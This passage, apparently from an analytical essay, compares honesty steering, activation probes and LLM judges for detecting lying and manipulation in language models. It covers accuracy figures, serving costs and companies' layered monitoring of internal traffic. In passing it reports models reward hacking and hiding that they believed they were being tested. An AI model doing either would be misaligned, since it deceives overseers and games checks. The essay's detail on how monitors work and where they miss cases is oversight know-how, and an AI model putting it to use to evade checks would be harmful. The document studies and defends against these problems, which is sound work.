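In tests on nine kinds of manipulation, such as false urgency or implied expertise that the model doesn't have, GPT-4.1's average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.946 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.859 to 0.929. Almost all of the gain came from cases that the judge had got wrong when given only the original.

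The method made some results worse. The AUROC of GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest judge, fell from 0.813 to 0.730 on all the manipulation cases pooled, apparently because the extra text led it to misjudge cases it had been getting right. On flattery about poems, which GPT-4.1 already detected well, the steered version lowered its AUROC from 0.957 to 0.907.

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that steering suits auditing better than deployment. A deployed steering vector has to work on every input, whereas an audit uses the steered text only as a reference, so the original assessment still stands if that text is poor. I think they are right about deployment, but their own control experiment undercuts the claim about auditing.

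Without a reference answer, GPT-4.1 had a pooled AUROC of 0.846 as a judge. Adding a random second answer from the unsteered model as a reference lowered this to 0.778, so a poor reference makes the judge worse. Using the steered version instead raised the AUROC to 0.911. A version written under a short honesty instruction raised it to 0.876, nearly half the gain from the steered version, without requiring access to activations.

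The steered text may also differ in style. For example, it mentioned more often that the writer was an AI, and a judge could be reacting to these disclaimers as well as to honesty.

### Serving cost and access to activations

Reading and changing activations both take very little computation. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs about 70 billion. Adding a vector takes just as little, which is consistent with Herbster and colleagues finding no measurable slowdown in their tests.

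A judge takes more compute because a second model has to process every conversation. EleutherAI's method runs its small judge four times per answer, and the contest rules allowed 30 minutes for 400 answers, or 4.5 seconds each. That is fine for checking answers afterwards but slow if a user is waiting. JUSSA needs a second answer as well as a judge, so using it on all traffic would roughly double the compute needed for generation, while using it on a random 1% would add about 1%.

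Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes using a second model to judge AI agents as slow and prohibitively expensive, because agents produce very long transcripts. Goodfire's probes caught cases of reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task, that monitors of written reasoning missed. Reward hacking isn't the same as lying, and Goodfire has an interest in this conclusion because it sells interpretability tools, but its point about cost is hard to dispute.

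A probe that takes little compute works well as a first filter for a judge that takes much more. Suppose the probe uses the loose threshold from earlier and passes 95 lies and 990 honest answers to a judge, which catches 85% of those lies and wrongly flags 2% of those honest answers. The judge then flags about 81 lies and 20 honest answers. It processes only 11% of the traffic, and four out of five flags are correct, compared with fewer than half for the single detector. These figures assume that the judge's false alarms are unrelated to the probe's, but in practice an honest answer that triggers one may well trigger the other.

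Customers of a closed model can't read or steer its activations, but they can run their own text monitor or the version of JUSSA that uses an honesty instruction.

### What companies run

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) is the most detailed recent account of such a sequence. It describes how the company monitors its internal traffic. Activation probes form the first layer. A model then reviews the activity, followed by an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and finally people respond. The system looks for misaligned and unauthorised behaviour in general, not just lies.

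OpenAI already reads activations with the probes while its models work, so part of the engineering needed for steering is in place. But it uses the readings to alert someone, and steering isn't one of its layers of safeguards.

Earlier accounts describe the same preference for finding problems and then fixing them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reviewed coding sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) looks for misbehaviour in how users react to a released model, which can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when a model built for long tasks misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, improved the model's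 alignment and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

Steering would have been a poor substitute in that last case. The company learned about the failures because they were visible, and it used them to build better tests. A steering vector that suppressed some of the failures might have made the rest harder to notice.

Companies also intervene directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes blocking among its safeguards, along with alignment training, isolated test environments and monitoring. Blocking an answer is crude, but its effect is predictable because the user gets no answer rather than an altered one that may be false.

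Before release, developers use model internals more freely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers read activations during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Using a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This also involved reading activations rather than steering them, although Eshuijs and colleagues cite research that steers models to suppress this kind of awareness during evaluations.

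There appear to be no public measurements of honesty steering in a live product, including how often it changes an answer or how many of those changes are improvements. A company could be using it without saying so, but the published results all come from experiments, mostly on open-weight models, with scenarios that researchers wrote.

A provider could test steering without any risk to its users by taking a random sample of real conversations, generating a steered answer to each one, and keeping those answers private. Reviewers would then compare them with the answers that users received, without knowing which were which. If 100 of 10,000 sampled answers were lies, most of the comparisons would be between two honest answers, the case where there is the least evidence on side effects.
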